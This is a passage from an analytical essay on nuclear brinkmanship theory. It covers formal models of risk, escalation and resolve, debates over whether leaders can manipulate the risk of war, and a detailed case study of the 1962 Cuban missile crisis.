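The result is less robust when only one side learns more. If the two sides start out alike, a small improvement in one side's information still helps, by half as much as improving both. If they start out different, it can do harm. In one example, B knows its own stake, while A knows little about its own except that it is probably near 0.5. A concedes almost at once against most opponents, and the chance of disaster is about 0.001%. Giving A slightly better information makes disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter don't know whether a large improvement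 on one side could do net harm when the sides start out alike, though their numerical searches have found no such case.

The proofs also do not cover stakes that both sides share, such as the amount of oil under a disputed seabed. Evidence that one side had found a lot of oil would make the other keener to hold on. They do not cover information that arrives during a crisis either, though the prospect of it might give both sides a reason to wait.

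### When force matters as well as nerve

In all these models a side can only stay or quit, and military strength plays no part. But governments in a crisis often have to choose how much force to use. Using more force makes a local victory more likely, but may also raise the risk of nuclear war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls this the power–risk trade-off. It argues that a threat of conventional attack can work against a nuclear-armed state if the attack can succeed without reaching the level of escalation the attacker wants to avoid.

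In the model of brinkmanship in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015), using more military power improves the challenger's odds on the battlefield but makes the fighting more dangerous. The added danger favors a defender who is willing to run more risk, so the challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

The model also formalizes the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. In the usual version, if both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight small conventional wars. In Powell's model, the strategic balance is less stable when each addition of force brings a larger increase in nuclear risk. This makes highly violent conflict less likely but less violent conflict more likely. The challenger avoids a large operation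 because it is too dangerous, and a small one may be the best option left. The 1999 Kargil War, a limited war that India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, is a common example of such restraint.

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) disputes the assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. An accident, a misread map or an attack on the enemy's command system is more likely in a longer war. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, so adding troops can make a war safer if it makes the result one-sided.

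In Schram's model, a conventional war ends at a rate of α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace. The hazard of a nuclear exchange is constant while the war lasts. If α is 1 per year and the nuclear hazard is 0.2 per year, a war between evenly matched sides has about a 5% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. The chance is less than 2% if either side has a 90% chance of winning.

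A government preparing for war therefore has a reason to avoid an even fight. It may send more troops if it expects to win, or fewer if it expects to lose, so that the war ends sooner. These effects are clearest when the forces are already unequal. When the odds are nearly even, the effect can run in either direction. In one of Schram's examples, nuclear risk leads the defender to choose a 52% chance of winning instead of 54%.

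Nuclear risk also changes how strong a defender must be to prevent a war. The defender must be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect to lose more than it gains by fighting. Let *v* be the value of the territory to each side and *c* the expected loss from each year of war, including the nuclear danger. If α is 1, the defender is willing to fight when its chance of winning is at least 1 − *v*/*c*, and the challenger stays away when that chance is at least *v*/*c*. To prevent war, the defender's chance of winning must therefore reach the higher of the two figures. For example, if each side loses 10 per year from ordinary fighting, and a 1% annual chance of a nuclear exchange with a loss of 1,000 adds another 10, then *c* is 20.

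| Value of the territory to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs, without nuclear risk | Chance of winning the defender needs, with nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% |

When the territory is worth 4, the difficulty is making the defender willing to fight, and nuclear risk makes this harder. When it is worth 8, the difficulty is deterring the challenger, and nuclear risk helps. Schram applies this to the Cold War, suggesting that nuclear danger may have made West Germany easier to defend but less important places harder to defend. This supports the early critics of massive retaliation, who objected to relying on nuclear weapons while cutting conventional forces.

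Increasing nuclear risk makes war less common in Schram's model, sometimes because the defender deters an attack and sometimes because the defender gives up the territory. Counting wars would treat both outcomes as peace, though they are very different for the people who live in the territory.

Schram uses the model to explain the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. Soviet leaders thought the revolution might spread and perhaps lead to a confrontation with the West. They sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and defeated the revolutionaries in eight days. If Schram is right, the danger of escalation was a reason to use overwhelming force, whereas Powell's model would predict restraint. But Hungary is weak evidence for the theory, because a government that wanted to crush a revolt would have good reason to send a large army even if nuclear weapons did not exist.

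The model also leaves out much of brinkmanship, since neither side can quit once the fighting starts and only the defender can choose its level of force. Schram notes that some results would change if the challenger could arm as well. He also excludes the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear danger arose without a conventional war. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model that crisis and let both sides act over time.

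### Results that do not depend on the rules

There are many models of brinkmanship, so it is hard to tell which conclusions hold generally and which depend on the rules of a particular game. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, looked for results that hold whatever the order of moves, offers and bluffs. They define a player's resolve as its private payoff from full-scale war, so a player that would suffer less in a war is more resolved.

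A crisis is called a contest of nerves if creating danger has the same direct cost for every type of player, however resolved. In every equilibrium of such a game, more resolved types run at least as much risk of war as less resolved ones and have at least as high an expected payoff.

The reasoning is short. Any way of playing the game gives some chance *R* of war and some expected value *S* from the peaceful outcomes. To a type whose payoff from war is *w*, it is worth *S* + *Rw*. Let type 2 be more resolved than type 1, and suppose each chooses the strategy that suits it best. Then:

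- Type 1 does not gain by copying type 2, so *S*₁ + *R*₁*w*₁ ≥ *S*₂ + *R*₂*w*₁.
- Type 2 does not gain by copying type 1, so *S*₂ + *R*₂*w*₂ ≥ *S*₁ + *R*₁*w*₂.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling terms leaves (*R*₂ − *R*₁)(*w*₂ − *w*₁) ≥ 0. Since *w*₂ is larger than *w*₁, *R*₂ cannot be smaller than *R*₁. Type 2 also does at least as well as type 1, because it could copy type 1's strategy and would suffer less if war came.

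Kenkel and Schram's result is compatible with Powell's finding that greater resolve can hurt, because the comparisons are different. Kenkel and Schram compare types that an opponent cannot tell apart and so treats alike, which makes private resolve an advantage. In the territory game above, A knew that an ordinary B had more to gain and changed its behaviour accordingly, so being known to have more to gain may not be an advantage. Even in that game, a resolute B ran more risk than an ordinary one. Kenkel and Schram's result also doesn't predict which of two opposing states will win, since each may misjudge the other.

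The result can fail when resolve also affects the cost of lesser measures, such as a blockade, an airlift or arming rebels. Kenkel and Schram call this a contest of capabilities. In their examples, a defender chooses between a mild measure, which secures 40% of the prize with a 5% risk of war, and a harsh one, which secures 75% with a 20% risk. The table gives the defender's average payoff from each measure.

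| Type of defender | Mild measure | Harsh measure |
|---|---|---|
| Contest of nerves, less resolved | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Contest of nerves, more resolved | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Contest of capabilities, less resolved | −0.085 | 0.04 |
| Contest of capabilities, more resolved | 0.275 | 0.18 |

In the contest of capabilities, the more resolved defender chooses the mild measure because it would lose only 0.1 by carrying it out, compared with 0.4 for the harsh one. The less resolved defender would lose nearly the same amount with either measure (0.45 or 0.5), so it chooses the harsh one, which brings more of the prize. An observer who judged resolve by the risks each defender took would rank the two in the wrong order.

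Kenkel and Schram give Western military aid to Ukraine as an example of a contest of capabilities. The aid carries some risk of a wider war, but Western governments send it because it helps Ukraine fight, not because they expect the risk to scare Russia into retreating. If many crises are like this, the fact that a government took a dangerous step does not show that it was practising brinkmanship.

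### A risk that both sides know

These models assume that both sides know the true probability of disaster, which nobody knows in a real crisis. In Sorokin and Winter's model, neither side knows when disaster will strike, but both know the probability that it will have struck by each level of escalation. In Powell's 2003 model, both know how the risk grows with time, and neither can speed it up or slow it down. In Schram's model, both know the nuclear hazard before they decide whether to fight.

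The neutrality result depends heavily on this assumption, because governments can offset a danger only if they know how large it is. The war of attrition with known payoffs shows how much a mistake about the hazard can matter. Suppose W = L = 1, C = 10, the true hazard is 1% per day, and both sides share the same belief about it.

| Hazard both sides believe in | True chance of disaster |
|---|---|
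| 0.1% per day | 53% |
| 1% per day | 10% |
| 10% per day | 1% |

If both sides underestimate the danger by a factor of ten, they concede a tenth as fast as they should, and the contest is more likely than not to end in disaster. But if they overestimate it by the same factor, they concede quickly and are fairly safe.

The assumption that both sides know the true hazard also matters for safety measures. Suppose better equipment halves the hazard from 1% to 0.5% per day. If both sides know this, they wait twice as long and the chance of disaster stays at 10%, but if neither side notices, it falls to about 5%. In this model, a safeguard therefore reduces the risk more when leaders do not rely on it, and leaders who underestimate the hazard face a greater chance of disaster than if they had understood it.

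## Can leaders really manipulate risk?

The models above assume a risk of nuclear war without explaining where it comes from. Even if two warships collide or a nuclear weapon explodes by accident, someone still has to decide to respond with nuclear weapons, unless a government has built a machine that retaliates automatically. Critics have therefore asked how Schelling's threat can leave anything to chance.

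### An accident needs a response

The objection becomes precise when the risk of nuclear war is split into the chance that a step such as a nuclear alert leads to a serious incident and the chance that a leader then responds with nuclear weapons. If the first is 20% and the second is 5%, the step carries a 1% risk of nuclear war. But a rational leader who expects nuclear war to destroy both sides will never respond with nuclear weapons, so the second figure should be zero, which makes the risk of nuclear war zero even if an incident is certain.

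Powell made this objection in 1985, before he built the models described earlier. In a passage that the political scientists Pauly and McDermott quote, he wrote that Schelling's threat also relies on an irrational act, and that because the act is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance".

The objection is strongest when both sides' nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate, because firing first would then gain nothing. If the forces could not survive, a leader who thought an attack was coming might rationally fire first, which was the danger Schelling had studied in 1958.

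Powell distinguished two ways of using nuclear weapons to coerce an opponent. In the risk model, a government takes steps that may lead to a loss of control. In the punishment model, it stays in control and inflicts limited damage while threatening more with the weapons it holds in reserve.

A step that risks all-out war and a limited strike can have the same expected loss. If all-out war would mean a loss of 100 for each side, a step with a 0.5% chance of causing it has an expected loss of 0.5. A limited strike could impose that same loss on each side with certainty, counting the reprisal. But limited punishment makes sense only if both sides can keep the exchange limited, whereas brinkmanship works only if they might fail to. An exchange of limited strikes is a war of attrition with certain losses. Powell thought that once both sides had forces that could survive an attack, only the punishment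 model would apply, because rational leaders would keep limited options from escalating.

Real plans have mixed deliberate punishment with the manipulation of risk. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President John F. Kennedy wrote to NATO's commander in Europe, Lauris Norstad, about how the alliance might respond to Soviet pressure. The options included air operations that would show Moscow a growing risk of nuclear war, and a few nuclear attacks meant mainly to demonstrate the will to use the weapons. Kennedy conceded that the Allies would only partly control the timing and scale of nuclear use. The punishment he was considering was deliberate, but it would have put pressure on Moscow partly because it might not stay limited.

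### Chance and choice together

In 2023, Pauly and McDermott replied to the objection. They accept that a nuclear war requires a decision but deny that the decision has to be rational or that the leader who started the crisis has to make it.

| Source of danger | Example | Who decides on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A collision or a mechanical failure | The leader, who has to interpret what happened |
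| Imperfect self-control | Panic, rage or belief in a false alarm | The leader, acting on emotion or a mistake |
| Imperfect control of subordinates | An officer who has launch authority or exceeds orders | The subordinate |
| Limited war | An attack that unknowingly crosses an enemy's red line | The enemy's leader |

In each case the second part of the risk is above zero. An accident alone is not enough, and Pauly and McDermott suggest changing Schelling's picture of the brink from a slope to a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge and can still choose whether to climb back up. This is frightening because neither climber knows how the other will choose when hurt, angry or afraid.

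Psychological research suggests that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. The same incident could therefore push one leader towards war and another towards a settlement. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the region. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Kissinger had no sure way to tell whether Dobrynin meant this or was bargaining.

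Wartime commanders have often ignored their superiors. In September 1944 Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bomber force, received clear instructions to concentrate on oil and transport targets in Germany. He kept bombing cities, and only 6% of his bomb tonnage the next month went to oil. Cases like this show that a government can lose control of its forces, but few of Pauly and McDermott's examples involve nuclear weapons, over which governments usually keep much tighter control.

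One of their examples closely resembles Schelling's threat, two centuries before he described it. In 1757 the French general Montcalm was besieging the British at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State. He warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. Montcalm's allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties. Montcalm had told the truth about his lack of control, but his warning did not bring a quick surrender, and the same lack of control left him unable to protect the British after they complied.

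### Does this rescue Schelling's theory?

Schelling had already mentioned panic, false alarms and delegated authority, so Pauly and McDermott are partly building on his work. But he wrote that the uncertainty must come from outside the threatener's control, while they argue that it can come from the threatener's own mind.

This preserves the premise that a crisis can be dangerous even when nobody wants a nuclear war. But it undermines many of the theory's predictions, because emotions affect the stakes as well as the hazard. In the formal models, a greater danger gives each side more reason to quit. But a frightening step may also humiliate the target and make yielding more painful, so the target may become less likely to give in even though the danger has grown. In the earlier example, raising L from 1 to 5 lifted the critical risk from 18% to 55%. If humiliation has that effect, a target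 that would have yielded rather than run a 25% risk of disaster may now be willing to run it.

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, raises further doubts. One contributor, Marika Landau-Wells, points out that a leader's possible reasons for launching create no pressure unless the target can imagine them too. She also argues that a risk of accidents that exists with or without a threat cannot help coerce anyone. A threatener can avoid this problem by raising the risk for the occasion, for example with an alert or by having its pilots fly dangerously close to enemy aircraft, which Schelling called the purest real example he knew.

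But the target may mistake an accident for a deliberate act. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to think their opponents are more united and better controlled than they are. Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, concludes that a reputation for competence makes this kind of threat harder to use. The same mistake also makes accidents more dangerous, because a government that takes a collision for a deliberate attack may retaliate.

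### Pretending to be mad

In the madman theory, a leader acts irrational, which is one of the methods on Ellsberg's list. Because the leader is still in control, this is a bluff in Schelling's terms.

President Richard Nixon gave the idea its name. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He told Kissinger to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that Nixon was "out of control". In October 1969 he ordered an alert meant to look like preparation for nuclear war. Eighteen B-52 bombers armed with thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away and circled nearby.

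North Vietnam did not give in. Nguyen Co Thach, one of its diplomats, later said that Nixon had wanted to seem unpredictable, but that his stick was getting smaller as American troops went home. This suggests that Hanoi both saw through the act and doubted what losses Nixon would still accept. The case therefore cannot show how well a more convincing act would have worked.

A leader who convincingly acts mad may give an opponent less reason to yield. Yielding makes sense only if it ends the danger, and a leader who really is mad may attack anyway. Rovner argues that such a leader cannot offer reassurance, because people would have to believe the leader had become sane again. Pauly and McDermott agree that the theory of brinkmanship has no good explanation of where this reassurance comes from.

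Secretary of State James Baker reduced the problem in 1991. He told Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces, the American people "would demand vengeance". Baker attributed the desire for vengeance to the public and tied it to one act, so Iraq could avoid provoking it without having to trust that anyone was sane.

### Do statesmen lose control?

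Historians also object that wars rarely begin with leaders losing control. The First World War is the usual counterexample. In the familiar account, railway timetables and mobilisation plans forced governments into a war that none of them had chosen. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that there was very little evidence for this and that the theory of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on this single case. He wrote that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, knew the danger in July 1914 and chose to let events take their course, which was "only an abdication of control" and not a loss of it.

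Trachtenberg still accepted part of the idea of bargaining through danger. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), he argues that governments could not seek a settlement separately from moving towards war, because the danger gave them their reason to compromise. This might explain why Germany showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end. Dale Copeland replies in the same forum that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If Copeland is right, war was not a disaster that both sides wanted to avoid, so 1914 is a poor example of brinkmanship whether or not anyone lost control.

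Quackenbush (2023) notes in *The problem with accidental war* that modern researchers increasingly see the war as the result of deliberate choices, while theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on accidental war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also considers truly inadvertent wars rare, though CNAS (2024) adds that incidents can push a crisis towards greater violence.

Szarejko and Arquilla recount two counterexamples from the political scientist Scott Sagan in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (2021). Sagan argued that a false warning of a French invasion set off the Seven Years' War in the eighteenth century, and that the Japanese attack in Manchuria in 1931 was unauthorised. People still made decisions in both cases, though one decision was based on false information and the other was made without government approval. The cases therefore fit Pauly and McDermott's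 account better than one in which events escape human control.

Brinkmanship can also work when inadvertent wars are rare. In the earlier example with C at 100, a government's critical risk was only 2%, so a very small danger could affect its behaviour. Pauly and McDermott count about twenty nuclear crises so far, none of which ended in nuclear war. The table shows how likely that record would be if every crisis carried the same independent risk.

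| Risk of nuclear war in each crisis | Chance that 20 crises all end without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 20% per crisis, but it barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from zero. Researchers have to look at how nuclear forces work to learn about small risks.

*The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) documents false warnings and other dangerous incidents in the American nuclear forces, including several from October 1962. It draws on a theory that accidents inevitably happen, eventually, in complex organisations where one failure quickly causes another. Routine procedures can also create dangers that no leader ordered. These findings are strong evidence that incidents happen, but weaker evidence that a leader would respond to one by starting a nuclear war, since no leader did.

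Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) comes closer to answering Powell. Posen studied conventional attacks that damage an enemy's nuclear forces, perhaps unintentionally. For example, an air campaign might destroy radars that the enemy needs to detect a nuclear attack. The enemy might then fear losing its ability to retaliate and decide to use its weapons while it still could. This decision could be a reasonable response to the belief that a disarming attack has begun, rather than a fit of rage. Posen accepted that some leaders might hold back even then.

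His mechanism supports the claim that a limited war can become nuclear, but it is hard to use as a threat. An attacker that does not know it is endangering the enemy's nuclear forces cannot be using that danger to apply pressure. If it does know, it may frighten the enemy into firing instead of yielding.

### Risks that nobody can measure

Leaders who want to manipulate a risk also have to judge its size. In Hymans and colleagues' roundtable, Janice Gross Stein argues that the use of nuclear weapons has no underlying probability distribution, so any figure is a subjective guess. In 2023 the analyst Kevin Ryan argued that President Vladimir Putin would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, while Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that this was very unlikely.

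A threat may work without an exact figure for the risk, as long as both sides agree that the step is more dangerous than doing nothing. But in the earlier calculations, a risk slightly too small to make the target yield was worse than no threat at all, and a government that cannot measure the risk cannot know whether it is large enough.

**The two sides may also judge the risk differently.** Suppose a target will yield if it thinks the risk of disaster is above 10%. If a naval operation carries a 15% risk but the target believes it is 5%, the target holds out, and both sides run the 15% risk for nothing. If the operation carries a 2% risk but the target believes it is 15%, the threatener wins with little danger to itself. A threatener therefore does best when its actions look more dangerous than they are. Since the target knows this, it has a reason to discount the apparent danger, and the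 threatener may have to create real danger to convince it.

The most direct evidence against the theory is that leaders in a crisis often try to make it safer. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have called the idea that leaders try to make crises more dangerous "the brinkmanship myth". Stein's account of the first year of the war in Ukraine supports them. Russia made veiled nuclear threats, but according to Stein it did not put its strategic nuclear forces on alert or take tactical weapons out of storage, and so gave up no control. Before the invasion, the United States had ruled out sending its own forces. It then supplied Ukraine with more powerful weapons step by step, checking Russia's reaction each time. China has also moved since 2014 from brinkmanship to more carefully calibrated escalation.

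Even Schelling wanted nuclear forces under firm control. In a December 1960 essay, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning. This is consistent with his theory if a government keeps the everyday risk low and raises it only in a crisis. But the better its safeguards, the harder it is to persuade an opponent that it might lose control of events.

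Caution can also be a sign that the danger had an effect. Washington kept its forces out of Ukraine because it feared that direct combat could lead to a world war, which is how the risk of escalation is supposed to restrain a government. Pauly and McDermott say that researchers who find no brinkmanship have been looking in the wrong place, because chance is present even when leaders try to stay in control. That is a fair point about danger in general, but it makes the theory that leaders manipulate risk harder to test, because no behavior could count against the theory if raising the risk and lowering it both count as evidence for brinkmanship.

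### Telling manipulation from endurance

A leader who manipulates risk and a leader who merely puts up with it may take the same step, such as ordering an alert. Several observations would help to tell them apart:

- **Reasons given in private.** A manipulator chooses a step because it is dangerous, even when a safer one would serve the military purpose equally well. Someone enduring risk treats the danger as a cost.
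- **Visibility.** A manipulator makes sure that the other side notices the danger.
- **Response to accidents.** After an unplanned incident, a manipulator uses it to press a demand, or at least leaves the dangerous activity running. A leader who is enduring risk apologises, stops the activity or tightens control.
- **Link to the demand.** A manipulator reduces the danger when the other side complies, and not much before.

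None of these would show that manipulation works. For that, the target's own records would have to show that it yielded because it feared a loss of control, not because it was militarily weaker or cared less about the dispute.

Nixon's alert shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. He ordered it to frighten Moscow and Hanoi and made it visible to the Soviet Union, so it looks like manipulation. But the danger he was advertising, his own loss of control, was invented. The real danger came from untrained crews loading the bombers at one base, and from two B-52s flying so close together that a classified Air Force report later called the operation unsafe. There is no sign that Nixon intended either risk or used it to put pressure on anyone.

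## The Cuban missile crisis as a test case

Most writers on brinkmanship use the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as their main example. Schelling discussed it in *Arms and Influence* in 1966, when part of the settlement was still secret. Historians have since obtained recordings of White House meetings, notes of Soviet leadership meetings and, from 2022, files from the Russian defence ministry. With these records, they can compare what each leader feared, and when, with what the theory predicts.

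### Thirteen days in October

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, planned to keep his nuclear missiles in Cuba secret until they were ready, and expected Kennedy to put up with them afterwards. He did not plan a contest in risk. *Blundering on the brink*, by Radchenko and Zubok, recounts that a Soviet commander had told him palm trees would hide the missiles, but officers who inspected the sites found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the construction work.

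Kennedy saw the photographs on 16 October. At first he and his advisers discussed only military action, and on 18 October he went over a timetable for air strikes that weekend. Support for an attack fell when the civilians learned that the military chiefs wanted a massive one. Kennedy also worried that some of the missiles might already be ready to fire. On 20 October his advisers voted 11 to 6 for a naval blockade over an air strike.

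Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally required a declaration of war. The same day, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, resolved not to let the crisis lead to war. It ordered the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, not to use nuclear weapons without instructions from Moscow. Ships carrying missiles stopped or turned back. By 25 October the Presidium was willing to withdraw the missiles if Washington promised not to invade Cuba, but it agreed to look for better terms first. According to Dixit and colleagues, Washington knew nothing of this.

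**26–27 October.** Khrushchev privately offered those terms on 26 October. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers suspected that hard-liners had forced this on him, but the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) indicates that Khrushchev raised the price himself. Saturday 27 October then became the most dangerous day of the crisis:

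- A Soviet missile unit shot down a U-2 over Cuba on the orders of officers on the island. The Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, explained that the unit had fired to stop the Americans getting photographs. On 28 October Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty".
- Another U-2, sampling the Arctic air for radiation, got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. American fighters took off over Alaska to protect it, and according to Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*, they carried nuclear-tipped missiles.
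- The captain of a Soviet submarine, B-59, came close to using a nuclear torpedo.
- American planners prepared an air strike for Monday 29 October, or Tuesday at the latest, and many of Kennedy's advisers expected an invasion to follow.

That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. He privately offered to remove the missiles from Turkey as well as promise not to invade Cuba. On 28 October Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's announcement that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba and ship them home.

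### Two stories about submarine B-59

American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear weapon. The better-known account of what happened comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who places the events underwater. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes hours of explosions from practice depth charges, temperatures above 45°C and men fainting from the bad air. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and to the political officer, Savitsky calmed down and brought the submarine to the surface.

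In the other version, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced that night. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, described American planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights and firing cannon past them. He said a captain might have dived, and then nobody below would have asked whether the planes had been aiming at the submarine. He did not say that Savitsky had tried to do this. But Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the National Security Archive (2022) that Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and delayed Savitsky. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo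 officer.

Both versions are open to doubt. Ketov was not on B-59, and the crew members who later supported his account had not seen what happened on the bridge. Arkhipov saw it, but he was defending the navy's reputation and avoided the subject of nuclear weapons.

On either account, a nuclear attack at sea may have depended on one exhausted man's mistaken belief that war had begun. This is strong evidence for Schelling's premise that a crisis can become nuclear without a decision by national leaders. But the incident can hardly have influenced either leader on 28 October, because the Americans did not know about it and the submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted that December. It therefore does not show that such a danger makes governments yield.

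### A thirteen-round model

Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a war of attrition with thirteen rounds, one for each day from 16 to 28 October. In each round both sides choose whether to concede or hold out. If neither concedes, disaster strikes with a probability that both sides know. If it doesn't strike, the contest continues the next day.

W and L are 1 for both sides. Each side's loss from disaster, C, is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A side with C below 1 prefers disaster to yielding, so each side has a 10% chance of being one that never concedes. The daily risk rises from 1% on 16 October to 100% on 28 October. It reaches 100% because American invasion plans would have gone ahead if Khrushchev had not given way that day.

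The solution works backwards from the last day, 28 October, when disaster is certain unless someone concedes. That round is the single-move game of chicken, so if the other side concedes with probability *q*, holding out and conceding are equally good when C = L + W*q*/(1 − *q*). The sides with most to lose from war drop out first, and by 28 October only those with C below 1.42 would still be in the contest. In equilibrium, those above 1.19 concede that day. This makes *q* 16%, which satisfies the formula because 1 + 0.16/0.84 = 1.19. On earlier days, a side at the threshold compares conceding now with waiting one more day and conceding then.

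| Date | Risk of disaster if neither concedes | A side concedes if its C is above | Chance that each side concedes | Chance of disaster that day, if the crisis has lasted until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | 1% | 9.85 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 19 October | 5% | 6.85 | 14% | 4% |
| 22 October | 10% | 4.33 | 14% | 7% |
| 24 October | 20% | 2.89 | 18% | 13% |
| 26 October | 50% | 1.80 | 23% | 30% |
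| 27 October | 75% | 1.42 | 21% | 46% |
| 28 October | 100% | 1.19 | 16% | 71% |

On the last Saturday of the crisis, the chance of disaster was nearly 50%. Dixit and colleagues put the chance over the whole crisis at nearly 60%.

The 60% figure appears to be a mistake. Under the model's own concession rates, one side or the other would have given in by the end of 21 October about 69% of the time, so at most 31% of crises could end in disaster. Adding up the daily chances of disaster, each weighted by the probability that the crisis lasts that long, gives about 16%. A figure near 60% is roughly right only for a crisis that has already reached 27 October, when the remaining chance of disaster is about 57%.

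Dixit and colleagues stress that the inputs are guesses. They tried other values and got broadly similar results. But they chose the daily risks in the middle of the crisis partly to match Kennedy's estimate, so the model cannot confirm that estimate. The model also assumes that either side could concede from 16 October, although Khrushchev did not know until 22 October that Kennedy was about to respond. If the crisis has lasted until 22 October, the same inputs give a 27% chance of disaster.

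The real crisis also lasted much longer than the model predicts. In the model, only about one crisis in 190 would still be going on the last Saturday. Dixit and colleagues infer that either both sides were very hard-line or they underestimated the danger until the final two days. The Soviet records suggest another explanation. By 25 October the Presidium was already willing to give up the missiles and was holding out for better terms, which is not an option in the model.

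### How likely was war?

People close to the decisions gave very different estimates of the chance of war. On 24 October, when the quarantine took effect, Kennedy put it at 20%. Others attribute to him a later estimate of "between one out of three and even". Ellsberg, then in a government working group, and his immediate superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They reasoned that Khrushchev would have to back down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because at the time he had not known how much control the leaders were losing.

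It is hard to believe that Kennedy would have chosen a risk as high as his later estimate. With W = L = 1, a critical risk of one third requires a C of 5, and a critical risk of one half requires a C of 3, so he would have had to think nuclear war was only three to five times as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba. His estimate may have covered war of any kind, not only nuclear war. Or he may have reached that level of danger by small steps, without ever agreeing to it.

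Some of the dangers were smaller than Washington feared. The warheads for the missiles in Cuba were stored as far as 300 miles from the launch sites, and Radchenko and Zubok report that Soviet troops would have needed 14 to 24 hours to bring them up. Kennedy did not know this or know about B-59's torpedo, so his estimate could have been too high or too low, and we cannot tell which from the peaceful ending.

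### Did Kennedy win a contest in risk?

Schelling saw the quarantine as a threat that leaves something to chance. It could not remove missiles already in Cuba, so any pressure it put on Moscow had to come mostly from the risk of escalation. Within three days of Kennedy's speech, and before any American offer on Turkey, the Presidium was ready to give up the missiles in return for a US promise not to invade Cuba.

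Robert Kennedy's meeting with the Soviet ambassador also looks like brinkmanship. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962), Kennedy warned that returning fire over Cuba would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. He mentioned, as if in passing, that some of the generals were "itching for a fight". He used an unplanned incident to press a demand, and blamed the danger on people the president might not be able to restrain.

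Khrushchev's demands also seem to have depended on how dangerous he thought Kennedy was. The US Navy let a tanker through the quarantine and waved on a freighter, the *Marucla*, after a brief inspection. An American columnist then suggested trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. According to Dixit and colleagues, these signs of moderation encouraged Khrushchev to ask for the trade. If so, Washington had to concede more to reach a settlement because the risk had been reduced, as the theory would predict.

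The main evidence against this reading is what the Americans said in private. Trachtenberg read the transcripts of the White House discussions and found that nobody wanted to keep raising the stakes to prove their resolve. The historian Michael Dobbs concluded from the tapes that Kennedy saw the quarantine as a way to gain time for a negotiated settlement. In the second week Kennedy repeatedly chose the mildest option his advisers discussed. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Navy to use a gentler procedure than its standard one, though the Navy mostly ignored him.

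The clearest case of someone deliberately raising the risk came from General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. According to Dixit and colleagues, he sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points, to where Soviet radar would detect them. He did this without Kennedy's knowledge, and Khrushchev responded only by protesting.

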